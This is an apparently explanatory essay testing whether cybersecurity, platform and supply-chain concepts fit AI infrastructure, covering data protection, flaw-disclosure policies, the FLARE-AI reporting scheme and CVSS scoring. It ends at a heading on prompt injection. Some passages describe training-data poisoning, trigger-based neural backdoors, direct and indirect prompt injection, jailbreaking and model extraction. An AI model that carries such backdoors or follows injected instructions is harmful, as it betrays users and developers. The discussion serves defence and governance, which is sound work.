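# Whether cybersecurity, platform governance and supply chain concepts apply to AI infrastructure

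## What cybersecurity, platform governance and supply chain security each assume

AI infrastructure consists of the electricity, data centres, chips, cloud services and trained models that artificial intelligence systems need to run, along with the programs that serve those models to users. Governments and companies often discuss it in terms borrowed from earlier work in cybersecurity, platform governance and supply chain security. They call a flaw in a model a "vulnerability" that needs a "patch", describe a large AI company as a "platform" or a "gatekeeper", and treat a shortage of chips as a problem of "supply chain resilience". People in each field developed these terms for specific problems: computers with too many users, websites full of strangers' posts, and factories waiting for parts. The terms work in those settings because they rely on certain facts about computers, websites and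 factories, which people usually don't need to state.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

People usually describe AI infrastructure as a stack in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it, but they divide the stack differently. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a think-tank essay on lessons for AI regulators from American telecommunications law, lists four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The chip designer NVIDIA lists five, with energy at the bottom. London Business School also starts with energy, and adds that the capacity and reliability of each layer limit everything above it. For questions of security and liability, the model layer must be divided further, because a trained model is a file of numbers, while the software that runs it is an ordinary program.

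| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Power stations and the grid supply the current that runs the chips and their cooling. |
| Data centre | A building houses the chips and gives them power, cooling and network connections. |
| Chips | Specialised processors do the arithmetic of training and running models. |
| Cloud | A provider rents out computing capacity over the internet, so that customers need not own chips. |
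| Model weights | The numbers that training produced determine how the model turns an input into an output. |
| Serving software | Programs load the weights onto chips, pass users' requests to the model and return its output. |
| Agents | Programs connect a model to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. |

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to book a train journey. The agent program sends the request and a list of available tools to serving software in a data centre. The serving software feeds the text through the model's weights, and the chips compute a reply, which may be an instruction to search a timetable. The agent program runs the search and sends back the results, and the cycle repeats until the agent buys the ticket or stops. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it is separate from training,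 the earlier process that produces the weights.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Some developers therefore keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models for anyone to download, after which no one can recall them. Either kind may be a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

### Cybersecurity: keeping users within their permissions

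Until the 1960s, protecting the secrets in a computer mostly meant guarding the room it stood in. Then many people began to use one machine at once, from terminals in other buildings. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) described how this arrangement was open to eavesdropping, wiretapping, and the copying or theft of files. In October 1967 the US Defense Department's research agency organised a task force on the subject. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), explained that physical isolation was no longer enough, because users were now spread out and shared the same equipment. The report also ranked systems by how hard they were to control. Control is harder when users can make a machine do more, so systems that only answer queries about a file were at the easy end, and systems that let users write any program they like were at the hard end.

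*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes security as a problem of authority, in a form that engineers still recognise. In its example of an airline's reservation system, a booking agent may make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to deny the booking agent that list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both employees are legitimate users of the same computer, and security means limiting each to what the airline allows.

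Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. Turned round into goals, these are confidentiality, integrity and availability, the triad that security specialists still use. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes the definitions from federal law:

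- confidentiality fails when someone discloses information without authority;
- integrity fails when someone modifies or destroys it without authority;
- availability fails when something disrupts access to information or to the system that holds it.

Federal agencies rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. NIST gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a military base. The live sensor readings are not secret, so confidentiality does not apply to them, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so integrity and availability both rate high. The system also holds routine office records, which rate low on all three. For each of the three, the system as a whole takes the highest rating of any information it holds, so it rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability.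 The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because an intruder could also learn how the system works.

These definitions depend mostly on the word "unauthorised", which Saltzer and Schroeder explain as contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. They add that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which they call the biggest complication. The "outside attacker" of cybersecurity is therefore somebody acting outside their permissions, who may well be an employee with an account. The definitions assume that the danger is to the system and comes from a person who misuses it.

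A vulnerability consists of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", according to *Vulnerability*, a definition from CERT/CC, a long-standing centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. For practical purposes, CERT/CC also calls it an undesirable, exploitable and "likely unintended" feature of software or hardware.

Both formulas compare what the system does with what somebody meant it to do. They assume that the system has a specified behaviour and that a flaw is a departure from it, and the rest of the vocabulary depends on this assumption. The specification can be incomplete or unwritten. Even if no document says that a login page must not display other people's passwords, engineers would call it a bug if one did. But people must agree on the intended behaviour firmly enough that two of them looking at the same event would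 both see a violation. Repair then has a clear meaning too, because a patch changes the faulty code so that the program does what its makers intended and leaves its other functions as they were.

Even for ordinary software, the assumption never provided certainty. Saltzer and Schroeder describe preventing all unauthorised use as a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require anticipating every possible threat. They advised refusing access unless a rule grants it, and keeping protective mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line. That advice assumes that an expert who reads the mechanism can tell what it will do.

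### Platform governance: other people's content and the way to market

Companies have benefited from the looseness of the word "platform". Gillespie, in *The politics of 'platforms'*, showed how firms such as YouTube used it to present themselves differently to users, advertisers and policymakers, as a technical base, a place to speak from or an opportunity. Cho (2023), in *Defining and Regulating Online Platforms*, noted that no US federal statute defined "online platform". Economists and regulators tend to mean a service that brings together separate groups who need one another. EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service, gives marketplaces, app stores, search engines and social media as examples.

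The book chapter *The Nature and Problems of Platforms* limits the term "platform" to services that let people with no tie to the operator interact with one another, usually at large scale and for many different purposes. Such a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. The chapter separates this meaning from an older technical one, a base on which others run their applications, as they do on a mobile phone. It also distinguishes fairly sharply between platforms and infrastructure companies such as Cloudflare, because most of these companies lack network effects, but it acknowledges that this distinction may be controversial.

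Platform governance is about who makes, or should make, the decisions that shape what happens on online platforms. *What is platform governance?* (Gorwa, 2019) describes it as layers of relationships among companies, users, advertisers and governments. Two quite different concerns have driven the subject: who is responsible for harmful content, and who controls access to customers.

The argument over content began with libel. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) explains that under ordinary American defamation law, a newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written it, while a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was circulating. In 1991 a federal court decided that the early online service CompuServe resembled a newsstand. In 1995 a New York court decided that its competitor Prodigy was a publisher, because Prodigy used screening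 software and "Board Leaders" to remove offensive messages. A company that moderated its message boards therefore took on more liability than one that left them alone. Congress removed that penalty in 1996 by granting online intermediaries immunity. The EU's Digital Services Act also shields services that transmit, cache or host what their users supply.

These rules assume that a third party made the content. Brannon and Holmes write that American law distinguishes between those who create content and those who give access to it, and that the decisive question is whether the service itself developed the material at issue. The European text, as *All DSA Recitals* reproduces it, likewise limits the exemption to information that users provide and excludes the host's own. A service therefore has the limited duties of a carrier only if a court can attribute the content to someone else, even someone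 anonymous. Otherwise, the service is responsible for the content as any other author would be.

Concern about who controls access to customers predates the internet. Brookings traces it to the "last mile", the physical line into the customer's home, which let telephone and cable companies decide who could compete with them. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the federal regulator to find and open such chokepoints. Google and Facebook grew on open networks, then built closed systems and used them to favour their own products. EPRS attributes the concentration of these markets to economies of scale and network effects, which can leave one firm with nearly the whole market. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", firms that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Such a rule assumes that the regulator can identify a route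 with a group of users on each side, and that the route has an owner the regulator can order to give others access on fair terms.

### Supply chain security: bad parts and late deliveries

A manufacturer buys parts from firms that buy parts from other firms, and it does not know most of them. Some parts arrive faulty. A carmaker that learns of a bad batch of brake hoses has to find out which cars contain them, recall those cars and replace the hoses. It can do this if it has kept a bill of materials, which lists the components in each product, and a record of where each batch went. Other parts do not arrive at all because of a fire, a strike, a war or an export ban. The manufacturer can then turn to spare stock, a second supplier or a design that accepts a different part. Resilience is the ability to keep working through such a failure or to recover from it quickly.

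Software has the same problem because programmers build on one another's code. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already includes the term "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program work on data without being able to leak it. A single product may now contain many borrowed libraries, and a flaw in one library reaches every product that includes it. The flaw may be deliberate. *The Nature and Problems of Platforms* mentions bad actors who slipped security holes into popular open-source libraries, and the holes then spread somewhat like a viral post. One definition in NIST's *weakness* entry places the problem in "a software, firmware, hardware, or service component" that could help introduce vulnerabilities. A software bill of materials lists such components, much as the carmaker's list covers hoses.

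Supply chain security assumes that a product consists of parts that someone can list and replace. It must be clear what belongs to each part. Two copies of a part with the same version number must behave alike, so that a warning about one applies to the other. Removing a faulty part must also remove the fault, and a substitute must exist that fits in its place. Protection against interrupted deliveries depends most on having a substitute, since a list of suppliers is little help to a buyer when only one of them makes the part.

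In supply chain security, a chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can stop the rest of the chain. Competition lawyers use the same word but have a different danger in mind. In Brookings' account of the AI stack, the owner of a layer may use it to shut out rivals, so the remedy is a duty to offer access on equal terms. A procurement officer worries that the only factory may burn down, and a duty to offer equal access would not replace the lost supply.

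### Cost, time and place

Behind the separate vocabularies lie three wider assumptions about digital technology.

Once a company has written a program, making another copy or serving another user costs almost nothing. Online content is also non-rivalrous, to use the economists' term from *The Nature and Problems of Platforms*, meaning that one person can read a post without leaving less of it for others. Social media companies could therefore spread information to billions of people, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* (2025) describes. Cybersecurity also depends on cheap copying, because a software maker that has written a patch can send it to every customer at little extra cost.

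Platform governance and cybersecurity both assume that people can detect and respond to events in time. The court in the CompuServe case thought it unfeasible for the company to examine every publication in advance, so the company became responsible only when it knew, or had reason to know, of the libel. European hosting rules also impose a duty once the host becomes aware of illegal material. Both leave time for a person to read a complaint, judge it and act before most of the harm is done. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately and publishes after an agreed interval, similarly gives engineers time to write a fix. Regulators have counted on much longer intervals. After the 1996 Act, the US communications regulator carried out its mandate through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

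One assumption is that hardware and energy are available from many places. A firm that starts an online service expects to buy or rent ordinary computers and add more when customers come. It expects to replace any machine that fails, and to move its work elsewhere if a data centre closes or a provider raises its prices. This assumption is harder to find in writing, perhaps because software companies seldom had reason to think about power stations. But standard advice on availability, such as keeping a backup site, relies on it, because the backup site must be able to get machines and electricity when the main site has lost them.

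## How to test whether a borrowed concept fits an AI system

A concept from cybersecurity, platform governance or supply chain security applies to an AI system if the facts it relies on are also true of that system. People can check this one concept at a time, without first agreeing on what AI is. The five-step test below is this reference's working method. No standards body has adopted it, and it can only find problems with assumptions that someone has written down.

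1. Write down what the concept assumes. A product recall, for example, assumes that the maker can find the copies it has sold and get them back.
2. Find the concept's counterpart at each layer of AI infrastructure, from electricity to agents. A recall might concern a batch of chips or a set of model weights. Some layers will have no counterpart.
3. Check each assumption at each of those layers. A chip company can trace a faulty batch and take it back, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.
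4. Decide whether to keep, adapt or replace the concept at that layer. Keep it if its assumptions hold. Adapt it if its purpose still makes sense but the usual method depends on an assumption that fails. Replace it if it would lead people to check or control the wrong thing.
5. Name an observation that would show the decision was wrong, and say who could make it.

A borrowed concept can fit one layer of an AI system and not another, so a question such as "do recalls apply to AI?" may have no single answer.

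### A worked example: protecting AI data

Organisations protect data by encrypting it, limiting who can open it and recording who did. Organisations that rely on these measures assume that they know what data they hold, that the data is sound when it arrives, and that harm comes later, when somebody reads it, changes it or blocks access to it without authority. They also assume that a person who inspects or tests the data can tell whether it is what it should be.

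For the second step, *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, lists seven components. Five are data or models: training data, testing data, model architectures (the design of a network, as opposed to the numbers it learns), model weights and the models themselves. The other two are software that carries data in and out: application programming interfaces, which let other programs send requests to a model, and software development kits, which give app makers ready-made code for sending those requests. The first five may be in storage, crossing a network or in use by a chip, so they appear at the cloud and chip layers as well as the model layer. None of the seven obviously corresponds to the electricity layer.

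Sherman finds that many of the risks to AI data are the same as those to any other data. NIST's standard control for stored information includes encryption, offline storage and special hardware to guard the keys, all of which are as useful for model weights as for payroll records. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, a university fears that an espionage firm will steal its health training data. The firm is skilled at breaking into routers and phones but cannot decrypt large datasets, and the university has too many devices to secure them all. The university therefore encrypts the data, keeps it offline when possible and isolates the keys, as it would for health records unrelated to AI.

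Sherman identifies at least two risks that existing practice does not cover well. One is the poisoning of training data, in which somebody plants bad examples so that a model trained on them makes serious errors or has a hidden weakness. Developers collect much of their training data from public websites. Encryption and access controls can stop an intruder from altering the data after collection, and an integrity check can show that nobody has, but these measures don't help if the page was already poisoned. The poisoner may not have broken into anything, since people are entitled to edit their own websites. These measures assume that data is sound when it arrives and that harm requires an unauthorised act, and neither assumption holds here.

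The other risk is a neural backdoor. An attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a specific trigger, such as a particular pattern in an image. Attackers can also build a backdoor into the model's architecture. Encryption does not help either. Ordinary testing may not help, because the model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. A buyer can confirm that the file is exactly what the supplier made and still not know what the model will do.

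Sherman does not sort the risks into keep, adapt and replace, but the fourth step of the test gives these results:

| Risk | Existing practice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of stored weights or datasets | Encryption, access controls and offline storage | Keep |
| Interception between systems | Encrypted transmission | Keep |
| Tampering after collection | Access controls and integrity checks | Keep |
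| Careless or hostile suppliers | Vetting, contract terms and audits | Keep, with added questions about poisoning and backdoors |
| Poisoning before collection | Integrity checks, which begin too late | Adapt by screening data before training |
| Neural backdoor | Checks that a file is unaltered | Replace with tests of the model's behaviour |

Screening still aims to ensure sound data, but it checks the data earlier. Sherman cites NIST guidance on removing poisoned samples and on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. The proposed remedies for backdoors are less mature. Sherman writes that general defences need more research and that researchers have studied images more than video.

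The fifth step is to decide what evidence would prove these decisions wrong. Keeping encryption would be a mistake if investigators found that thieves regularly obtained the data while the encryption and access controls worked as intended. A security team can check the screening by planting poisoned samples and counting how many get through. It can also put a backdoor in a model and ask colleagues who do not know the trigger to find it. If they usually fail, buyers cannot rely on testing a model's behaviour and must rely on knowing who trained it and on what.

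These results do not extend to the agent layer. Sherman leaves agents out because their permissions and partial autonomy complicate the analysis. An agent may also take instructions from text it reads, a problem known as prompt injection.

### How analogies have changed policy

Data protection also shows how a comparison can mislead a debate. Sherman recounts that by about 2018, many people in Washington believed that "data is the new oil" and that the country with the most data would lead in AI. Many policy papers then advocated weak privacy laws so that the United States could beat China. Later, attention moved from training data to the theft of model weights, and the data security rules that had seemed to hold the United States back now looked useful for protecting US companies.

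Maas's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI from the Institute for Law & AI, also examines the comparison of data to oil. This comparison suggests that data belongs to whoever extracts it, and leaves out what happened before the extraction. Calling data a kind of labour suggests that the people who produced it have a claim to it. Maas says that analogies are more or less suitable for a purpose, rather than right or wrong.

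Several of Maas's cases concern institutions and courts. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. This supported a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. In *What's in a Name?*, Branch (2020) calls this a foundational metaphor, meaning that the comparison is part of the label and people can use it without noticing. In the mid-2000s, American courts hearing censorship cases tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

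It is hard to tell from such histories how much the words mattered, because the US military might have wanted a cyber command whatever people called the internet. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment that allows a firmer answer, in which a metaphor for crime changed some opinions but not the majority view. Most participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures. Those who read about it as a "virus" also preferred law and order, but by a smaller majority, and they put more emphasis on measures similar to those used in public health.

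*Naming is framing* (Potter, 2025) argues that misleading terms in cybersecurity obscured human agency, inflated expectations and distorted accountability. Potter's example is calling people the "weakest link". People who use the phrase blame the employee who opened a bad attachment rather than whoever designed a system in which one attachment could do so much damage. In a 2022 interview with DIGIT, Potter warned that the phrase can weaken an organisation's security culture. She sees AI governance repeating the mistake with "alignment", "black box" and "hallucination". Alignment usually means making a model pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

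Her concern has some experimental support. Flinders University's *Understand 'phishing'?* (2026) describes a study in which Sky Marsen and Robert Biddle compared figurative terms such as "phishing", "virus" and "trojan" with more literal explanations. People understood incidents significantly better from the literal explanations. The study measured understanding, so it does not show that the figurative terms led to worse policy, but it is a reason to state a concept's assumptions in plain words before using it.

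### Whether AI needs concepts of its own

Some scholars would consider the test unnecessary, either because they see AI as ordinary computing or because they think it is too different for any borrowed concept to fit.

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that "AI" is not a useful name for something to govern. He describes what people call AI as a digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software, with applications too numerous and diverse to be a separate subject. His best argument is that every problem people attribute to AI arose earlier, as the internet and other forms of computing developed. He adds that governing AI would in practice mean controlling data, chips, cloud services and software. A government that calls this "AI policy" may overlook the harm to free expression and competition across the digital economy.

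But an old problem may still need a new solution. People have always had to worry about bad data, and the controls they developed still miss poisoned training data. Mueller could reasonably reply that screening datasets is just more digital governance, but then the two sides would disagree only about the label, since both would accept that something must be added to the old controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a less sweeping claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. According to the blogger oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the resulting policy is that governments should reduce uncertainty and rely on resilience against catastrophic risks,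 because drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. This is a strong argument for caution about irreversible measures because it does not require certainty about the future.

The same essay, *AI is not normal technology*, also contains the best objection. It argues that the two scholars move from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The second does not follow from the first, since a technology can spread slowly at first and still be unlike anything before it. The essay accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, though for different reasons. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not cover laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

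Even if AI is a normal technology, a particular older concept may not fit it. Electricity was normal in this sense, and countries still had to write new safety rules for it. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht agrees that AI is in many ways a normal technology but argues that product regulation suits it badly. Under product rules, a regulator decides whether the harms of one product are acceptable. But the knowledge and teaching ability that make a general model a good tutor can also help a criminal, and a regulator cannot easily remove one use without the other. Some harms also come from many products together. If smartphones and social media did damage teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have caught it. Leicht would instead regulate the inputs, such as the companies that build models and the computing power they use, and admits that this means accepting some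 preventable harm.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object to borrowed categories in general. They describe an "analogy trap", in which policymakers classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure so that existing rules can apply. They write that the EU's AI Act treats AI as all three at different points. It requires some systems to pass assessments as products do, sorts them by risk as infrastructure within regulated sectors, and gives them disclosure duties like those of an intermediary. Their best argument is that each category brings its own duties, and nobody has worked out how these duties fit together or who is responsible for anything they don't cover. They compare this to cryptocurrency, which American authorities have treated as property for tax purposes, as a commodity, and in some cases as a security.

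In place of these categories, they propose treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others must organise their behaviour around it, if they treat its outputs as decisions, and if they cannot easily bypass or override it. One of their examples is a bank's fraud detector that leads to frozen accounts. They stress that the claim is about how such systems function in institutions and does not make them persons.

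The replacement is also an analogy, so it is open to the same objection. The authors justify it by comparison with corporations, which the law came to treat as actors because doing so was practical. They base their proposed institutions on American federalism and James Madison's separation of powers. They also concede that reasoning by analogy is a normal and often successful way for institutions to learn, which weakens the case against borrowing concepts in general.

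The same test applies to the concept of an "actor". Treating a corporation as an actor is useful because it can own assets, sign contracts and be sued. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not claim that AI systems can do these things, and they write that the systems cannot explain themselves, promise reform or rebuild trust. They also leave open who should be accountable when an AI-mediated decision causes harm, although one of their main complaints about the older categories was that those categories left the same question open. Some of their examples do not clearly meet their own criterion, because humans did override the systems, though perhaps not easily. Amazon scrapped its biased recruiting tool, and the British government dropped its 2020 exam-grading algorithm after a public outcry.

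Terms from outside computing law also carry assumptions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects to psychological words such as "memory", "values" and "trust", which people developed to describe beings with bodies and inner lives. When Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make its Bing chatbot "confused", the word suggested a disoriented person, although the change was in the statistical pattern of the output. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds a similar problem in "agent", which has a minimal technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. Both works analyse concepts and do not measure effects on policy, but they give reason to doubt that AI's own vocabulary is safer than borrowed terms.

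New concepts also have a practical drawback. Sherman warns that people who regard AI data as wholly new may overlook established protections, which many organisations have yet to put in place. The data example mostly supports Mueller, since ordinary controls handled all but two of the risks, though his historical argument does not explain those two. The example provides little evidence about agents, where the case for a new concept may be stronger.

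### The same word in different jurisdictions

A concept's meaning may also change between jurisdictions. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China to find out whether governments that all speak of "safety" mean the same thing by it. The texts dated from 2023 to 2025 and included the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

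Their program looked at 15 words at a time, counting fixed phrases such as "high risk" as one word, and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ [−log p(x, y)]

Here p(x) is the probability of finding term x in a stretch of text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang discarded most weak links and joined the rest into a network for each jurisdiction. They also measured which terms had the most links, and which had links to other well-connected terms.

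The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.383), where "reliability" came second. In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan*, the word for safety, was "stability" (0.242). The best-connected terms in the EU texts included "conformity assessment" and "notified body", an organisation that certifies products. In the American texts they were areas of life such as education, employment and finance, and in the Chinese texts they concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as social and technical infrastructure.

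The differences are plausible, but the method may exaggerate them. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so the comparison is partly between one English word and a broader Chinese one. The collection also mixes laws with executive orders and strategy papers, and a law that sets up product assessments will mention them often. Word patterns also don't show how officials apply the texts.

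The English term "AI security" is similarly ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that it can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack or the effects of advanced AI on national security. Two officials could agree to improve AI security and then fund different work. The first step of the test must therefore record who is using the concept, under which law, and on what assumptions.

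## Reporting and fixing flaws in AI models

Software companies and security researchers have a well-established procedure for dealing with vulnerabilities. Suppose a researcher discovers that a photo-sharing program lets any user open another user's private album. The procedure usually has seven steps:

1. Find the flaw, reproduce it and work out which versions of the program have it.
2. Report it privately to the program's maker.
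3. Assign an identifier, usually a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that everyone calls the flaw by the same name.
4. Score its severity, so that users know what to fix first.
5. Write a patch.
6. Publish the details when the patch is ready or an agreed time has passed.
7. Install the patch on every affected machine.

Steps 2 and 6 make up coordinated disclosure. The procedure also suits the ordinary programs that surround an AI model. It works less well for flaws in the model itself, because there is no faulty line of code to find and replace.

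### Finding a flaw and getting someone to accept the report

Researchers look for flaws in AI models by red-teaming, or acting as attackers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) explains why this is harder than testing software. Most software flaws come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check user input, and an expert can usually find them by reading the source code. A model's failure may come from a few pieces of training data whose effect appears much later, and testers often see only the model's inputs and outputs. A model's answers also tend to vary, so an attack that works once may fail on the next try.

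A researcher who can demonstrate a flaw still needs somewhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors from Gartner's product lists. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Of the 168 vendors with a channel, 120 (71%) did not mention AI in their policies, and 48 mentioned AI flaws. In total, 216 of the 264 vendors (82%) had no AI-specific policy.

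A company that does not mention AI may still accept a report about it. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI section, but the company patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Only seven companies explicitly refused all reports about AI. The policies that did discuss AI flaws treated them very differently:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
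|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eight vendors excluded flaws for having no demonstrable security impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five said the problems were not reproducible, and four said the risk was low. Two said they could not patch the flaw, which is the reason that matters most for the rest of the procedure. OpenAI wrote that such issues "cannot be fixed directly". Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible.

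A software company might also reject a report that shows no impact or that its engineers cannot reproduce, but the "expected behaviour" reason is more specific to models. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability requires a breach of some security policy, and a user who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive may not have breached one. Piao and colleagues compare this to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop correcting abusive letters. But people do expect chatbots to refuse some requests, and developers train them to do so. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents in the study, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The 41% figure comes from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy harms.

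### FLARE-AI: sending one report to several developers

The same attack may work on models from several companies, and a researcher who reports it to one company cannot assume that the others will hear about it. Sinha and colleagues describe a method for extracting training data from a model. The researchers who discovered the method told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

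Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers did not know where to report a flaw. Each system had its own categories and collected different details; one form had seven fields and another had 53. Few developers shared reports with competitors. Most forms did not systematically collect the model's version or how the reporter had accessed it, although an engineer needs to know whether the flaw appeared on the company's website or in another firm's product.

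Their open-source reporting scheme, available online as an early demo, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions follow. A full report has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. The program then writes a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to a selection of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

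Software already has organisations, such as CERT/CC, that coordinate the handling of a flaw among several makers. FLARE-AI mainly broadens what people may report. Its definition of a "flaw" closely follows CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but also covers breaches of safety policies and other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intended harm. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would qualify. A single submission also alerts both incident databases and developers, and the scheme remains compatible with CVE records.

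Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of the reporting scheme with security researchers, who filed real flaws they had found earlier. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the scheme leads to more reports or faster repairs. The scheme also cannot make a developer act, so a company that treats jailbreaks as out of scope can ignore a well-written report about one.

### Identifiers and severity scores

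A CVE number normally refers to a flaw in specific versions of a specific product, so an application that is vulnerable to prompt injection can get one. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) lists CVE-2024-5184 as an example of direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, and CVE-2025-46059 as an example of indirect injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. However, Palo Alto Networks, in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, considers new kinds of AI flaw to be outside the CVE programme's scope. The two positions are compatible if a CVE number covers one application's failure but not the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in text they read.

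Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, tested how well existing records describe AI flaws. They collected 295 security advisories that mentioned language models or related tools, published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They found only known types of coding error. Among the most common was letting an outsider's input run as a command. They then classified 100 of the advisories using a list of AI risks from OWASP, a foundation for application security. Supply chain problems were the most common, at 44%, followed by excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) at 20% and prompt injection at 18%.

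In one example from Shifat and colleagues, the advisory correctly records that a package called spacy-llm could run an attacker's code, but it has no field for the part that prompts and the model's output play in the attack. A security team searching the database for flaws involving models would have to read the descriptions one by one, as the researchers did. Their finding that AI brings no new type of weakness is sound for code, but it is weak evidence about models, because GitHub's advisories cover software packages and somebody had already recognised each of these flaws as a software problem.

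Severity scores have a different difficulty. Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual method, combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how badly it damages confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the basic formula is:

Score = exploitability + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The score is rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* gives prompt injection an exploitability of 3.89, a high impact on integrity (0.56) and no impact on confidentiality or availability. The score is therefore 3.89 + 6.42 × 0.56, or 7.5, rated "High". If the model can also read private files, the impact on confidentiality rises to 0.56 and the score to 9.1, or "Critical". If the model has no tools and can only write a misleading summary, the impact on integrity is low (0.22)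 and the score is 5.3, or "Medium".

The same model could therefore deserve any of the three ratings, depending on what its owner has connected it to. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, and the scoring system lets each organisation adjust a score to its circumstances. For a model, that adjustment may matter more than the original score. The formula also doesn't account for how often an attack works. It rates attack complexity as low or high, which is a crude way to describe an attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries. Some vendors have written their own rules. Piao and colleagues report that Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI flaws and that Google assesses both impact and probability.

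Public agencies are also less able to check vendors' scores than they used to be. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database, where analysts used to add severity scores and product details to every CVE record. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse them all and now concentrates on the most dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there". The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST will no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation that issued the CVE number has already given one. That organisation is sometimes the vendor, so the company responsible for a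 flaw may also provide its only official score.

### Why prompt injection is so hard to patch

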